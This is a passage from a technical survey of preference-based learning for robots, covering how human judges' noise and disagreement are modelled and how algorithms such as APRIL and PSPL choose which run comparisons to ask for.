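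Whether A or B ranks higher depends on whether the log-odds are taken before or after averaging over pairs of runs. If enough judges compare whole runs, the log-odds for each pair give the difference in return, up to an unknown scale factor. That difference is +15 in 40% of pairs and −5 in the other 60%, so the average is +3, the true gap between the policies. Counting wins first and then taking the log-odds gives −0.41.

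This works only if the judges disagree often enough, because the log-odds are infinite when all of them give the same answer. In a test where they trained a language model to produce less toxic text, Assmus and colleagues recorded each difference as +1 or −1. For A and B, this would give an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so A would again rank higher.

The length of the segments involves a trade-off. If the judges watch N steps in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of a segment is at most

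$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

The first term grows with L, because the same viewing time covers fewer segments. The second term shrinks, because more of the score comes from what the judge has seen, but it shrinks slowly. With γ = 0.99, the judge's error about the future retains 96% of its size with segments of 5 steps, 83% with 20 steps and 61% with 50.

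In simulations with three robots, at least one of these segment lengths gave better results than the competing methods on the longest runs. On one of the robots, the best segment length increased with the viewing budget, as the formula suggests. But the simulated judge didn't have to predict the future, because Assmus and colleagues calculated its estimate from the rest of the run. A person who sees only the segment would not have this information. The method also needs many answers from the judge. With runs of 1,000 steps, segments of 20 steps and 50 answers per pair, 100 rounds of training require about 11 million answers.

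Another option is to return to comparing whole runs, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does to reduce the errors that come from a wrong model of the judge. If two runs begin in the same state and continue until the task ends, the judge doesn't have to predict what happens next. Knox and colleagues note that the partial-return and regret models then make identical predictions, as long as nothing in the environment is random. If the environment is random, a judge of whole runs can still prefer A to B even when B has the higher average return, because B's run is usually the worse one.

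## Modelling the errors and disagreements of the people who judge

The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models put all of a judge's inconsistency into one random error. In practice, answers can conflict for at least four reasons:

- The judge slips, for example by pressing the wrong button or misremembering an earlier run.
- The judge sees no real difference between the runs and more or less guesses. This happens when two good runs are very similar, and also early in training, when both runs are hopeless.
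- The judge's criteria change. Someone who at first only wants the robot to arrive may later care how smoothly it drives.
- Different judges want different things, or some take less care than others.

Repeating questions can help identify why answers conflict. A judge who slipped will usually correct the answer the second time, while an indifferent judge changes it about half the time. If a judge's criteria have changed, the new answers to similar questions shift in the same direction. Judges with different tastes disagree with each other, but each answers consistently. When a person will answer only a few dozen questions, however, repeats leave too few for new comparisons, so many methods instead build an assumption about errors into the fitting.

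A judge's indifference early in training can do lasting harm. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) warn in *Programming by Feedback* that a judge who sees only hopeless runs may answer inconsistently, which leads to a poor estimate and more hopeless runs.

### The ridge noise model

In 2013, Akrour and colleagues designed Interactive Bayesian Policy Search for judges who make mistakes or lose interest. The estimated return is still a weighted sum w·μ of the time the robot spends in each state, but the weight vector w now has length 1, which fixes the scale of the estimate. The algorithm now keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over possible weight vectors given the judge's answers, instead of selecting a single w.

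For two runs with descriptions μ_i and μ_j, let z = w·(μ_i − μ_j) be the utility gap. In the ridge noise model, the judge can make a mistake only if the gap is smaller than a threshold δ:

$$P(i \succ j \mid w,\delta) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le -\delta \\[2pt] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{z}{2\delta} & -\delta < z < \delta \\[2pt] 1 & z \ge \delta \end{cases}$$

If δ is 0.4, the judge prefers the better run 62.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1, 87.5% when it is 0.3, and always when it is 0.4 or more.

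Nobody knows δ, so the method assumes that it takes a new random value for each judgement, with all values between 0 and M equally likely. Averaging over δ then removes it from the formula. For a positive gap z below M, the judge is certain to be right whenever δ is less than z, and the sloping part of the model applies otherwise:

$$P(i \succ j \mid w) = \frac1M\left[\int_0^z 1\,d\delta + \int_z^M \left(\frac12 + \frac{z}{2\delta}\right)d\delta\right] = \frac1M\left[z + \frac{M-z}{2} + \frac z2\log\frac Mz\right]$$

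Collecting terms gives

$$P(i \succ j \mid w) = \frac12 + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1+\log\frac{M}{|z|}\right),$$

which also holds for negative gaps down to −M. At a gap of M/4, the probability is about 0.80. The table compares this with Gaussian and logistic noise, using noise scales that make all three models agree at M/4:

| Utility gap | Ridge, averaged over δ | Gaussian | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
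| M/20 | 60% | 57% | 57% |
| M/4 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| M/2 | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| M | 100% | 99.96% | 99.6% |

The differences are small, and the main argument for the ridge model is that M is easier to choose than the scale of Gaussian or logistic noise, because it has the same unit as utility. If the entries of each μ add up to 1, for example, no gap can exceed √2. Setting M to √2/2 then means that the judge never misranks two runs whose gap is more than half this maximum.

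That certainty is also a weakness, because judges can slip even when the answer is obvious. If the judge presses the wrong button for a pair whose true gap is above M, the true utility function gets a probability of zero, and no later answer can raise it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* avoids this problem by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, so the predicted error rate never falls below 5%.

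Akrour and colleagues also considered a fixed δ. This makes learning faster when the judge is consistent, but one mistake on a pair with a large gap can distort the estimate much more. Suppose M is 0.5 and a judge correctly answers 20 questions with a gap of 0.1, then makes a mistake on one with a gap of 0.4. Suppose also that a wrong utility function agrees with all 21 answers, with a gap of 0.1 each time. If δ is fixed, the mistake is possible only if δ was above 0.4 throughout, which makes the 20 correct answers unlikely. The wrong function then fits the answers about 400,000 times as well as the true one. With a new δ for each judgement, it fits only about 70 times as well, and four more correct answers would make the true function fit better if, for each new pair, the true function gives a gap of 0.1 and the wrong one gives −0.1.

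A changing δ also allows for judges who change their minds, and Akrour and colleagues add that several people could take turns judging. But the model treats a change of mind as noise. Answers given before the change keep their full influence, so the new answers have to outweigh them.

### Updating the estimate with weighted samples

To obtain the posterior, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of all the judge's answers:

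$$p(w \mid \text{answers}) \propto \prod_t P\big(z_t(w)\big)$$

Here z_t(w) is the gap in favour of the run that the judge preferred in judgement t, if w is the true weight vector. Before the first judgement, all directions of w are equally likely. The exact average over this distribution is hard to calculate, so the algorithm uses samples:

1. It draws thousands of weight vectors at random and gives each the same share of the total probability.
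2. After each judgement, it multiplies every vector's share by the probability of the judge's answer under that vector. It then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1.
3. To estimate a policy's return, it averages w·μ over the vectors in proportion to their shares.
4. When a few vectors hold most of the probability, it draws a new set from the current posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk that visits probable vectors more often.

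Suppose there are only four vectors, M is 0.5, and the vectors give gaps of 0.3, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.3 in favour of the preferred run. Under these vectors, the judge's answer has probabilities of 95%, 80%, 20% and 5% respectively. Their shares change from 25% each to 48%, 40%, 10% and 2%. A common measure of how many samples still contribute is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which here falls from 4 to 2.5. In one of their tests, Akrour and colleagues used 10,000 samples and drew new ones whenever this measure fell below 2,000.

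The large-margin method produces only one set of weights, but the spread of w·μ across the sampled weights shows how uncertain a policy's estimated return is. The algorithm also uses this uncertainty to choose what to show the judge next.

### A posterior over policies

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) applies the same kind of reasoning to policies instead of utility functions. It assumes that the judge has a target policy in mind, with unknown parameters θ, and prefers whichever of two short runs looks more like it. Both runs start from the same state. The distance d(τ,θ) between a run τ and the target policy is the expected sum, over all time steps, of the differences between their states and actions. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the probability that the judge prefers run τ_i to run τ_j is

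$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j \mid \theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\tau_j,\theta)-d(\tau_i,\theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

The algorithm samples policies from the posterior and uses the most probable sample, so it doesn't need a separate search for a policy that scores well on a return estimate. However, calculating d for each candidate policy requires many runs in a simulator that can start from any state. The model also treats any difference from the target policy as worse, even when a run reaches the goal faster than the target policy would.

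Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, including swinging up a two-link robot and balancing a bicycle, and it learned the target policy in all four. The judge was a program that had access to a near-optimal policy and followed the assumed noise model exactly, so the tests don't measure how well that model describes people.

Akrour and colleagues report that Programming by Feedback, which uses the same noise model and posterior as the 2013 method, needed fewer judgements on two of these tasks. Keeping a pole balanced on a cart took about 2 judgements instead of 15, and balancing the bicycle took 15 instead of about 20. They attribute the improvement on the bicycle to estimating utility from behaviour, which requires a fifth as many parameters as estimating it from the policy directly. But their simulated judge watched much longer runs, so the method may take more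 of a person's time even though it needs fewer judgements. For the cart, three full-length runs in the 2014 test add up to 9,000 steps, while 15 pairs of 20-step runs add up to 600.

### Tests on physical robots

In the 2013 experiment, an e-puck with a small camera had to drive up to another robot whose lights were on. Akrour and colleagues divided what the camera could see into 16 states: five distances in each of three directions, plus "nothing in sight". A person watched each 80-step run, then touched the robot's front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, or the back sensors if it was worse.

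After five judgements, the robot reached its target in all five repetitions of the experiment. In one repetition, the judge had made a mistake at the third judgement, preferring a run that spent much less time at the target. The weight of "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others, and the robot followed a bad policy. It recovered after one more judgement.

This is encouraging, but the researchers were the judges, and they gave the robot a model of how its actions changed what it saw. They also report no comparison with a version without the noise model, so it's unclear how much it contributed to the recovery. On such a small task, one good answer might have been enough even without the noise model.

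The 2014 paper adds a test on Nao, a humanoid robot, which had to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. With 13 possible states, this took 10 judgements on average over five repetitions. With 20 states, it took 24, but the target was also harder to reach, at least ten actions away (the full length of a run) instead of five.

### The cost of distrusting a good judge

The designer has to choose M before knowing how reliable the judge is, and the algorithm never adjusts M. The method therefore allows for mistakes but doesn't learn how often a particular judge makes them.

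Akrour and colleagues studied the effect of choosing the wrong M on a five-by-five grid, where a simulated robot had to get from the centre to a corner. Half of its attempted moves failed at random. A program acted as the judge and made mistakes according to the ridge model, with a true M of 1/4, 1/2 or 1. The fitting algorithm assumed an M that was either correct or too large. They averaged the results over 21 repetitions, each with up to 60 judgements.

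The judge's actual reliability mattered most. The robot learned faster from the best judge, whose M was 1/4, than from a judge whose M was 1/2, even when the algorithm assumed an M of 1 for the best judge and the correct M for the other. But assuming too high an M still slowed learning, because each answer then had less effect. If a utility function gives a gap of 0.1, an answer that agrees with it is 7.6 times as likely as the opposite answer when M is 1/4, but only twice as likely when M is 1.

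The best judge also made more mistakes when the algorithm assumed an M of 1 than when it correctly assumed 1/4. The judge was a program with the same settings in both cases, so the extra mistakes probably came from the runs it was asked to compare. Akrour and colleagues explain that a distrustful algorithm learns more slowly and keeps showing runs that are hard to tell apart, which causes more mistakes. When the algorithm assumed the correct M, the error rate fell quickly as the robot improved.

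Sebag (2013), in *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, sums up the lesson as "a bit of care is helpful; not too much". The evidence doesn't cover cases where the algorithm overestimated the judge's reliability. That error could be worse under the ridge model, which may then rule out the true utility function altogether.

### Labels that contradict the reward

Real people can disagree with a task's written reward far more often than these simulated judges made mistakes. In the two pen-turning datasets that Yang and colleagues used, people disagreed with the reward 60% and 55% of the time. Slips or indifference can only bring the rate closer to one half, so a rate reliably above one half requires a systematic difference, such as judges caring about something the reward omits.

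With only 100 comparisons in each set, the evidence for a systematic difference is fairly weak. If the judges had guessed every answer, 60 or more contradictions would occur about 3% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) provides better evidence that people use other criteria. Its authors, who knew the tasks well, compared short segments of simulated robot runs. They often disagreed with a program that added up the task's reward, partly because the program ignored context such as whether a robot in a maze was heading the right way. Their answers were clearly not guesses, since robots trained on them averaged 49 in the maze tasks, compared with 59 for robots trained on the true reward, and both scored about 84 on walking and hopping tasks.

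The kind of reward model made a large difference. The Preference Transformer took earlier steps into account and gave some steps more influence than others. With the same human answers, a model that scored each time step separately averaged only 20 in the maze tasks. A judge's good answers look like random errors when the reward model can't express the judge's criterion.

Yang and colleagues tried to simulate the human disagreement by reversing answers at random in tests with a four-legged robot. Their method still outperformed its competitors with 20% of the answers reversed, but its advantage shrank as the rate approached 50%. They conclude that poor human labels limited performance on the pen task. However, reversing half the answers at random destroys all the information in them, whereas people who consistently apply another criterion provide plenty of information about that criterion.

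The algorithm can't determine which of the two goals is right. Akrour and colleagues note that it can detect only whether a judge's preferences are consistent with each other, not whether they match what the judge is trying to achieve. A judge whose preferences are consistently wrong would therefore appear perfectly reliable.

### Several judges

Large collections of comparisons usually come from many people. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes crowd workers who disagree about the same pair of robot runs. One prefers the first run, another prefers the second, a third calls it a tie and a fourth gives no answer.

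One approach is to estimate how reliable each judge is. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this idea to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the correct answers and the judges' error rates together. In a simple version, the algorithm starts with the majority answer to each question and counts how often each judge disagrees with it. It then retakes the vote, giving a judge with error rate e a weight of log((1 − e)/e), and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. A judge who is wrong 10% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and outvotes two judges who are each wrong 30% of the time, with weights of 0.85 each.

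If a judge is wrong more than half the time, their weight becomes negative and their answers count in reverse. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes earlier work that uses systematically incorrect advisers in a similar way. This works only if the algorithm has other evidence of which answers are correct, usually from the other judges. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) estimates reliability without knowing any correct answers, but in its tests every judge answers every question, so with ten judges each comparison requires ten judgements.

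A judge who disagrees with the majority may also simply want something else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, separate the two possibilities. For judge k, the log-odds of preferring option i to option j are

$$\gamma_k(\mu_i-\mu_j) + U_k\cdot(V_i-V_j)$$

Here μ_i is option i's score in the judges' shared ranking, and γ_k is how strongly judge k follows that ranking. The vector V_i lists other qualities of the option, and U_k gives how much more or less judge k likes each one than the other judges do.

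In one example, a programming expert and two general evaluators compare three answers to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. The expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, and the other two do so only 15% of the time. Combining the three gives A a win rate of 31% over B, and collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong conclusion seem more certain. Adjusting γ_k for each judge doesn't help, because it can only stretch or reverse the whole shared ranking, whereas the expert agrees with the others that C is worst and disagrees only about A and B. The extra term captures this disagreement, but the shared ranking still puts B first, so somebody has to decide that the expert's opinion should count for more.

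With robots, another option is to train different policies for different groups of users. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that a separate policy for every user may be impractical for devices such as medical exoskeletons, whose software needs safety validation. Their method fits a small number of reward functions, one for each group. It assigns each user to the group whose reward function best explains that user's answers, refits the reward functions, and repeats. Users outside a group still have a little influence on its reward function, which prevents the reward function of a very small group from overfitting to the group's few answers.

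In simulated walking and running tasks with few and noisy answers, the resulting policies served users better overall than either one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. The users were simulated too, and they labelled single segments as good or bad instead of comparing them. Real preferences may not fall into clear groups, and the designer has to choose the number of groups in advance.

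### Judgements along named criteria

Some disagreements occur because one run can be better in some respects and worse in others. Suppose a robot has to put toast on a plate. In one run, it may use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic. In another, it may use the spatula but drop the toast. A judge could reasonably prefer either run.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let judges name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare two full runs on each criterion. A single neural network, shared across all the criteria, takes a run and a written criterion and outputs a score, which enters the Bradley–Terry model in the usual way.

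Because the criterion is text, the network can learn that "speed" and "fast" mean nearly the same thing. For the toast task, judges compared 295 pairs of runs and gave about 1,477 judgements under 41 labels, or roughly five per pair. Judging a pair on all its criteria took longer than giving one overall preference, but each judgement took about 50% less time because the judge had to watch the runs only once.

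Across four tasks with a real robot arm, policies trained this way beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 test runs per method. Clearer judgements probably explain only part of this gain, because the policy also receives a separate score for each criterion. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the fast runs in its initial data all used the left-hand peg. It still learned the task by combining the scores for speed and for the correct peg. On another simulated task, the new method succeeded 84% of the time, and a method based on overall preferences succeeded 79% of the time with the same number of judgements, a difference within the margin of error.

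The labels also show how criteria change. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the judge at first commented on whether each fold happened. Once folding was reliable, the judge commented on wrinkles and alignment instead. If the judge had given only overall preferences, the algorithm might have treated this change as inconsistency.

But separate criteria don't produce a single return estimate. Torne and colleagues choose a target score for each criterion when they run the robot. To rank policies by one number, somebody would have to decide how much hygiene matters compared with not dropping the toast.

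## Choosing which comparison to ask for next

A judge who compares two runs gives one of two answers, so each comparison provides at most one bit of information. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh make this point in *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for choosing questions. A comparison provides the full bit only if both answers are equally likely beforehand. If an algorithm can predict the answer with 90% confidence, the comparison provides less than half a bit. A person may answer only a few dozen questions, so it matters which ones the robot asks.

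### The utilities that remain possible

Suppose the judge never makes a mistake and the utility of a run is a weighted sum w·μ of its description. Each answer then rules out every weight vector that implies the opposite answer. The weight vectors that agree with all the answers so far form the consistent set, or version space.

Take a robot with three clusters, where all directions of w are equally likely at first. The judge prefers a run spent entirely in cluster 1 to a run spent entirely in cluster 2, so w₁ is greater than w₂, and half of the possible directions remain. Comparing clusters 2 and 3 in the same way would split the remaining directions unevenly, because w₃ is greater than w₂ in two-thirds of them. It is better to compare a run divided equally between clusters 1 and 2 with a run spent entirely in cluster 3, which splits the remaining directions exactly in half.

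If every question halves the set, ten answers reduce it to about a thousandth of its original size. With several hundred clusters, though, even that thousandth contains very different utility functions. If the judge can make mistakes, the posterior over weights replaces the set.

### Expected utility of selection

An even split doesn't guarantee a useful question, because both runs may be poor. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues therefore borrowed a criterion from research on recommender systems, where a customer picks one product from a short list. The expected utility of selection (EUS) is the average utility of whichever option the judge will prefer. For a new run with description μ_x and a current best run with description μ_*, an error-free judge gives

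$$\text{EUS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\max(w\cdot\mu_x,\; w\cdot\mu_*)\big]$$

Suppose only two weight vectors remain, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally likely. The current best run is (0.5, 0.5), and the robot can show either (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.4) next:

| True weights | Utility of current best | Utility of (1, 0) | Utility of (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
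| EUS if the robot shows this run | | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Either question would reveal the true weights. The question that shows (1, 0) has the higher EUS because the robot gains 0.5 if the judge likes the new run, compared with 0.1 for (0.6, 0.4). If the judge dislikes the new run, the robot still has its current best run.

Expected posterior utility (EPU) measures how well the robot could do after it hears the answer, including with policies that the judge has not seen. For a set of options S, the two definitions are

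$$\text{EUS}(S) = \sum_{i\in S} P(i)\;\mathbb{E}[u(i)\mid i], \qquad \text{EPU}(S) = \sum_{i\in S} P(i)\;\max_y\, \mathbb{E}[u(y)\mid i],$$

where P(i) is the probability that the judge picks option i, and the averages are over the posterior after that answer. If the robot can produce both (1, 0) and (0, 1), both questions in the example have an EPU of 1, because the robot would know which of the two to produce. Without asking, it could expect only 0.5.

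EPU is never lower than EUS, since the robot can always keep the option the judge picked. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove that if the judge makes no mistakes and the algorithm can choose every option in the set, the set with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU, and the two values are equal.

Their proof starts with any pair and replaces each option with the best policy given that the judge picks that option. This turns (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) into (0, 1) and (1, 0). The judge will pick the better of the two new options, so the new pair's EUS is at least as high as the old pair's EPU, and in this example both are 1.

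When the judge makes mistakes, the connection depends on what kind they are. It still holds if the judge picks each inferior option with the same small probability, as long as the algorithm may use a smaller set. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model with noise level β, the pair with the highest EUS has an EPU within 0.28β of the highest possible. That is a small loss, since a judge comparing two runs whose utilities differ by 0.28β would pick the worse one 43% of the time. In one very noisy example with β = 1, the best pairs by EUS and by EPU were different, but their EPUs differed by only 0.015.

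This is useful because EUS takes much less computation. To calculate a question's EPU, an algorithm has to search for the best policy after each possible answer, and each search might take a robot thousands of trial runs. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that even with 187 ready-made products, finding the best question took about 30 minutes by EPU and 7 minutes by EUS. Repeating the replacement step until the set stopped changing took 0.15 seconds, although it doesn't always find the best set.

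The proof doesn't cover the four-step loop, where one of the two runs is always the current best. If descriptions didn't have to add up to 1, a run described by (0.8, 0.8) would have an EUS of 0.8, the highest of any option in the example. But the judge would certainly prefer that run, so we would learn nothing about the weights from the answer, and its EPU would also be 0.8 instead of 1. In the loop, choosing by EUS can therefore mean picking a sure improvement over a question that would lead to a better policy later.

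### How APRIL approximates the criterion

The average over all consistent weights is impractical to calculate when w has hundreds of entries. APRIL, the 2012 version of the four-step loop, uses two weight vectors instead, one for each possible answer:

1. The robot runs a candidate policy without the judge and records its histogram μ_x.
2. The algorithm adds the constraint that this run beats the current best to the judge's earlier answers. It solves the large-margin problem and obtains weights w⁺ and the objective value F(w⁺).
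3. It does the same with the opposite constraint and obtains w⁻ and F(w⁻).
4. It scores the new run with w⁺ and the current best with w⁻, divides each score by its objective value, and adds the results.
5. If the candidate's runs vary, it averages this total over several of them. The candidate with the highest total becomes the next demonstration.

In symbols, the total is

$$\text{AEUS}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w^+\cdot\mu_x}{F(w^+)} + \frac{w^-\cdot\mu_*}{F(w^-)}\right]$$

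Each large-margin solution approximates the average of the consistent weights that imply one of the answers. The inverse of F is used in place of the probability of that answer. If few consistent weights imply an answer, only a long weight vector can separate the runs by the required gap, so F is large and the answer has little influence. The two inverses don't add up to 1, so they are only a rough substitute for probabilities.

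Suppose the judge has not compared any runs yet, and the first run was (0.5, 0.5). For the candidate (1, 0), the two weight vectors are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), each with an objective value of 1, and the total is 1. For (0.6, 0.4), they are (5, −5) and (−5, 5), each with an objective value of 25, and the total is 0.04. APRIL therefore favors (1, 0), as the exact criterion does, but by a much larger factor. If no slack is needed, the total at this stage is twice the squared distance between the two histograms, so APRIL starts by showing the run whose histogram is farthest from that of the first run.

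APRIL also doesn't need the 2011 method's separate bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. Because w⁺ is calculated as if the judge will like the new run, any cluster that only this run has visited gets a positive weight instead of zero.

Akrour and colleagues first tested the approximation on artificial data with 10, 20, 50 or 100 dimensions. In each of 101 trials, they drew a random target utility and 1,000 random points that stood for robot runs. The algorithm repeatedly chose a point to compare with the best so far. APRIL's criterion performed about as well as an estimate of EUS from 10,000 sampled weight vectors. As the dimension grew, its performance gradually declined and choosing points at random caught up. In few dimensions, picking the point with the largest single coordinate worked surprisingly well at first, probably because a linear utility is highest at an extreme point.

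They then tested the whole method on two standard problems, again averaging over 101 runs. In the mountain car problem, an underpowered car has to build up momentum to leave a valley. The cancer problem is a 12-month version of the drug-dosing task on which Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested their race. The baseline, inverse reinforcement learning, started with an expert's run and found an optimal policy after about seven rounds in the mountain car problem and in the second round in the cancer problem. APRIL caught up after about 15 comparisons in both. CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolutionary search, had not caught up by the end of either test.

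The judges in these tests were programs that applied a fixed rule, such as preferring the car that reached the top sooner. The figure of fifteen comparisons therefore applies to a perfectly consistent judge. Akrour and colleagues also didn't run the full method with randomly chosen questions, so the tests don't show how many comparisons the choice of question saved.

### Learning the utility itself

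Other criteria are meant to estimate the judge's weights as accurately as possible. Volume removal selects the pair whose answer will, on average, eliminate the most posterior probability. If p is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first run, the expected amount eliminated is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a serious flaw in this criterion. Two identical runs also make p one half, so a question that reveals nothing gets the highest possible score. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search usually stops at a different pair. Even then, the questions can be very hard to answer. A robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, from 0 to 10 metres per second, may ask whether the judge prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

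Their alternative is information gain:

$$I = H(p) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(P(i \succ j \mid w))\big]$$

Here H is the entropy of the answer, which is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how unsure the algorithm is about what the judge will say. The second measures how unsure a judge with known weights would be. A good question has a high first term and a low second term, which means the algorithm can't predict the answer but the judge can answer easily.

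The following table applies three criteria to the earlier example, now with Bradley–Terry noise of β = 0.1:

| Run shown against (0.5, 0.5) | Volume removal | Information gain | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.94 bits | 0.75 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.16 bits | 0.52 |
| (0.5, 0.5), an exact copy | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 about a Fetch robot, which has an arm on a mobile base. Each participant answered 15 questions from each criterion in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. With simulated judges, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal, but only slightly fewer than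 random questions did. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard criterion for learning preferences.

The criterion can also penalize a question for what it requires, such as the judge's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract this penalty from the information gain, and the robot stops asking when no remaining question's gain outweighs its penalty.

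An algorithm can also choose comparisons that target particular uncertainties. Merker and colleagues assume a choice model in which the person mainly pays attention to the features that are still unclear. Maximizing information gain then selects pairs of runs that differ in those features.

Information gain doesn't depend on whether either run is good. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) explains why this becomes a problem late in learning. The most informative runs are those that the current estimate can't rank, and the method finds them by looking for descriptions nearly perpendicular to the estimated weights. Once the estimate is close to the truth, these runs have a true reward of almost zero. The judge would therefore keep seeing poor behaviour once the robot has learned what to do. EUS avoids this because it gives a pair of poor runs a low score.

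### Asking several questions at once

Calculating the best question can take longer than answering it. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured waits of 79 to 189 seconds per question in five simulated tasks. Choosing ten questions at a time reduced the wait to about 4 to 6 seconds per question. In a tossing task, people needed about 100 questions for the estimate to settle, so the total wait would fall from about four hours to under seven minutes. These timings somewhat favour batches, because the batch method chose from a pool of 500,000 ready-made pairs while the slower method searched all possible runs.

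Bıyık and Sadigh choose ten questions at a time by successive elimination. They start with 200 good questions, then repeatedly find the two most similar and discard the less informative one, until ten are left. Taking the ten best questions works badly because they tend to be nearly identical, so one answer makes the others redundant. On an artificial problem, successive elimination needed fewer questions on average than the other batch methods. Choosing one question at a time needed fewer still, because each choice could take every earlier answer into account.

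Bıyık and Sadigh also prove a guarantee for volume removal, but it is weak. With batches of ten, the method may need 23 times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove 90% as much volume. The figure is this high because the proof counts only one question in each batch as useful.

A pool of ready-made pairs may also lack the best question. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) reports experiments on tuning the controller of a simulated wheeled robot. In every experiment, constructing questions directly in the continuous space of settings reduced the tracking error at least as well as picking them from a pool, though in some cases the two methods performed about equally well.

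### Looking for the best policy

A robot doesn't need exact weights if many weight vectors lead to the same best policy. In Akrour and colleagues' simplified RiverSwim, for example, a policy's score is the sum of the weights of the states it reaches, so going all the way to the right is best whenever every weight is positive. The APReL library includes two methods for this situation. One shows the best runs for two plausible weight vectors, chosen so that following the wrong one would greatly reduce the return. The other, Thompson sampling, draws weights at random from the posterior and shows runs that would be best under them. Bıyık and colleagues report that these methods need fewer answers when the goal is to find the best behaviour rather than the weights.

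Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, develop the second idea into a method with a guarantee. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), starts from an existing set of comparisons and keeps one posterior over reward functions and another over how the robot's actions change its state. It then repeats these steps:

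1. It draws two reward functions and two models of the environment from the posteriors.
2. It calculates the best policy for each combination of reward function and model.
3. The robot runs both policies once, and the judge compares the runs.
4. The algorithm updates both posteriors.

Early on, the two draws usually differ a lot, so the policies do too. As the posterior narrows, both policies tend to be good, and the comparisons focus on the remaining uncertainty about which policy is best. After K comparisons, the algorithm returns the best policy for the most probable reward function and environment model.

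The guarantee concerns simple regret, the difference in expected return between the best policy and the one that the algorithm returns. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, the regret is with high probability at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S^2 A H^3}{K}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. It is far too loose to tell a robot's owner how many comparisons to collect. For the four-by-four grid, with 16 states, four actions and 16 steps, the total reward can be at most 16. Ignoring constants and logarithms, bringing the bound down to a tenth of that takes about 1.6 million comparisons.

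The full bound also falls exponentially with the number of comparisons in the initial set, and faster if the judge is reliable. But a thousand comparisons of the same two poor runs can't reveal the best policy, so this benefit must depend on how much useful behaviour the initial runs cover, which the formula doesn't include.

In simulated tests on RiverSwim and the mountain car, a practical version of PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods. This version randomly leaves out some comparisons, adds noise to the prior and refits, then treats each fit as a draw from the posterior, which avoids calculating the posterior exactly. In these tests it began with 1,000 simulated comparisons, which one of the earlier methods didn't use.

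*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that comparisons needn't be much less efficient than numerical scores. It gives an algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy from comparisons of runs, with the same guarantee on the amount of data as a similar algorithm that learns from the total reward of each run. Both guarantees describe the worst case, so the two algorithms may still perform differently in practice.

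### The judge's memory and eyesight

PSPL shows two new runs for every comparison, so 20 comparisons require the judge to watch 40 runs. In APRIL, the judge compares each new run with the best one so far and watches only 21. This nearly halves the viewing time but relies on the judge's memory of a run that may be from many demonstrations ago. If the judge wrongly prefers a worse run, that run also becomes the standard for later comparisons, which makes it easier for later runs to be preferred. Replaying the best run from time to time would reduce this risk but add a little viewing time.

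Comparisons with the best run also tend to become less informative as the robot improves, because fewer new runs beat it. If only one in ten does, each answer provides less than half a bit of information on average. The algorithm can look for closer comparisons by making small changes to the best policy, but those runs are also the hardest to tell apart. In the ridge noise model, a judge makes mistakes only on such close pairs.

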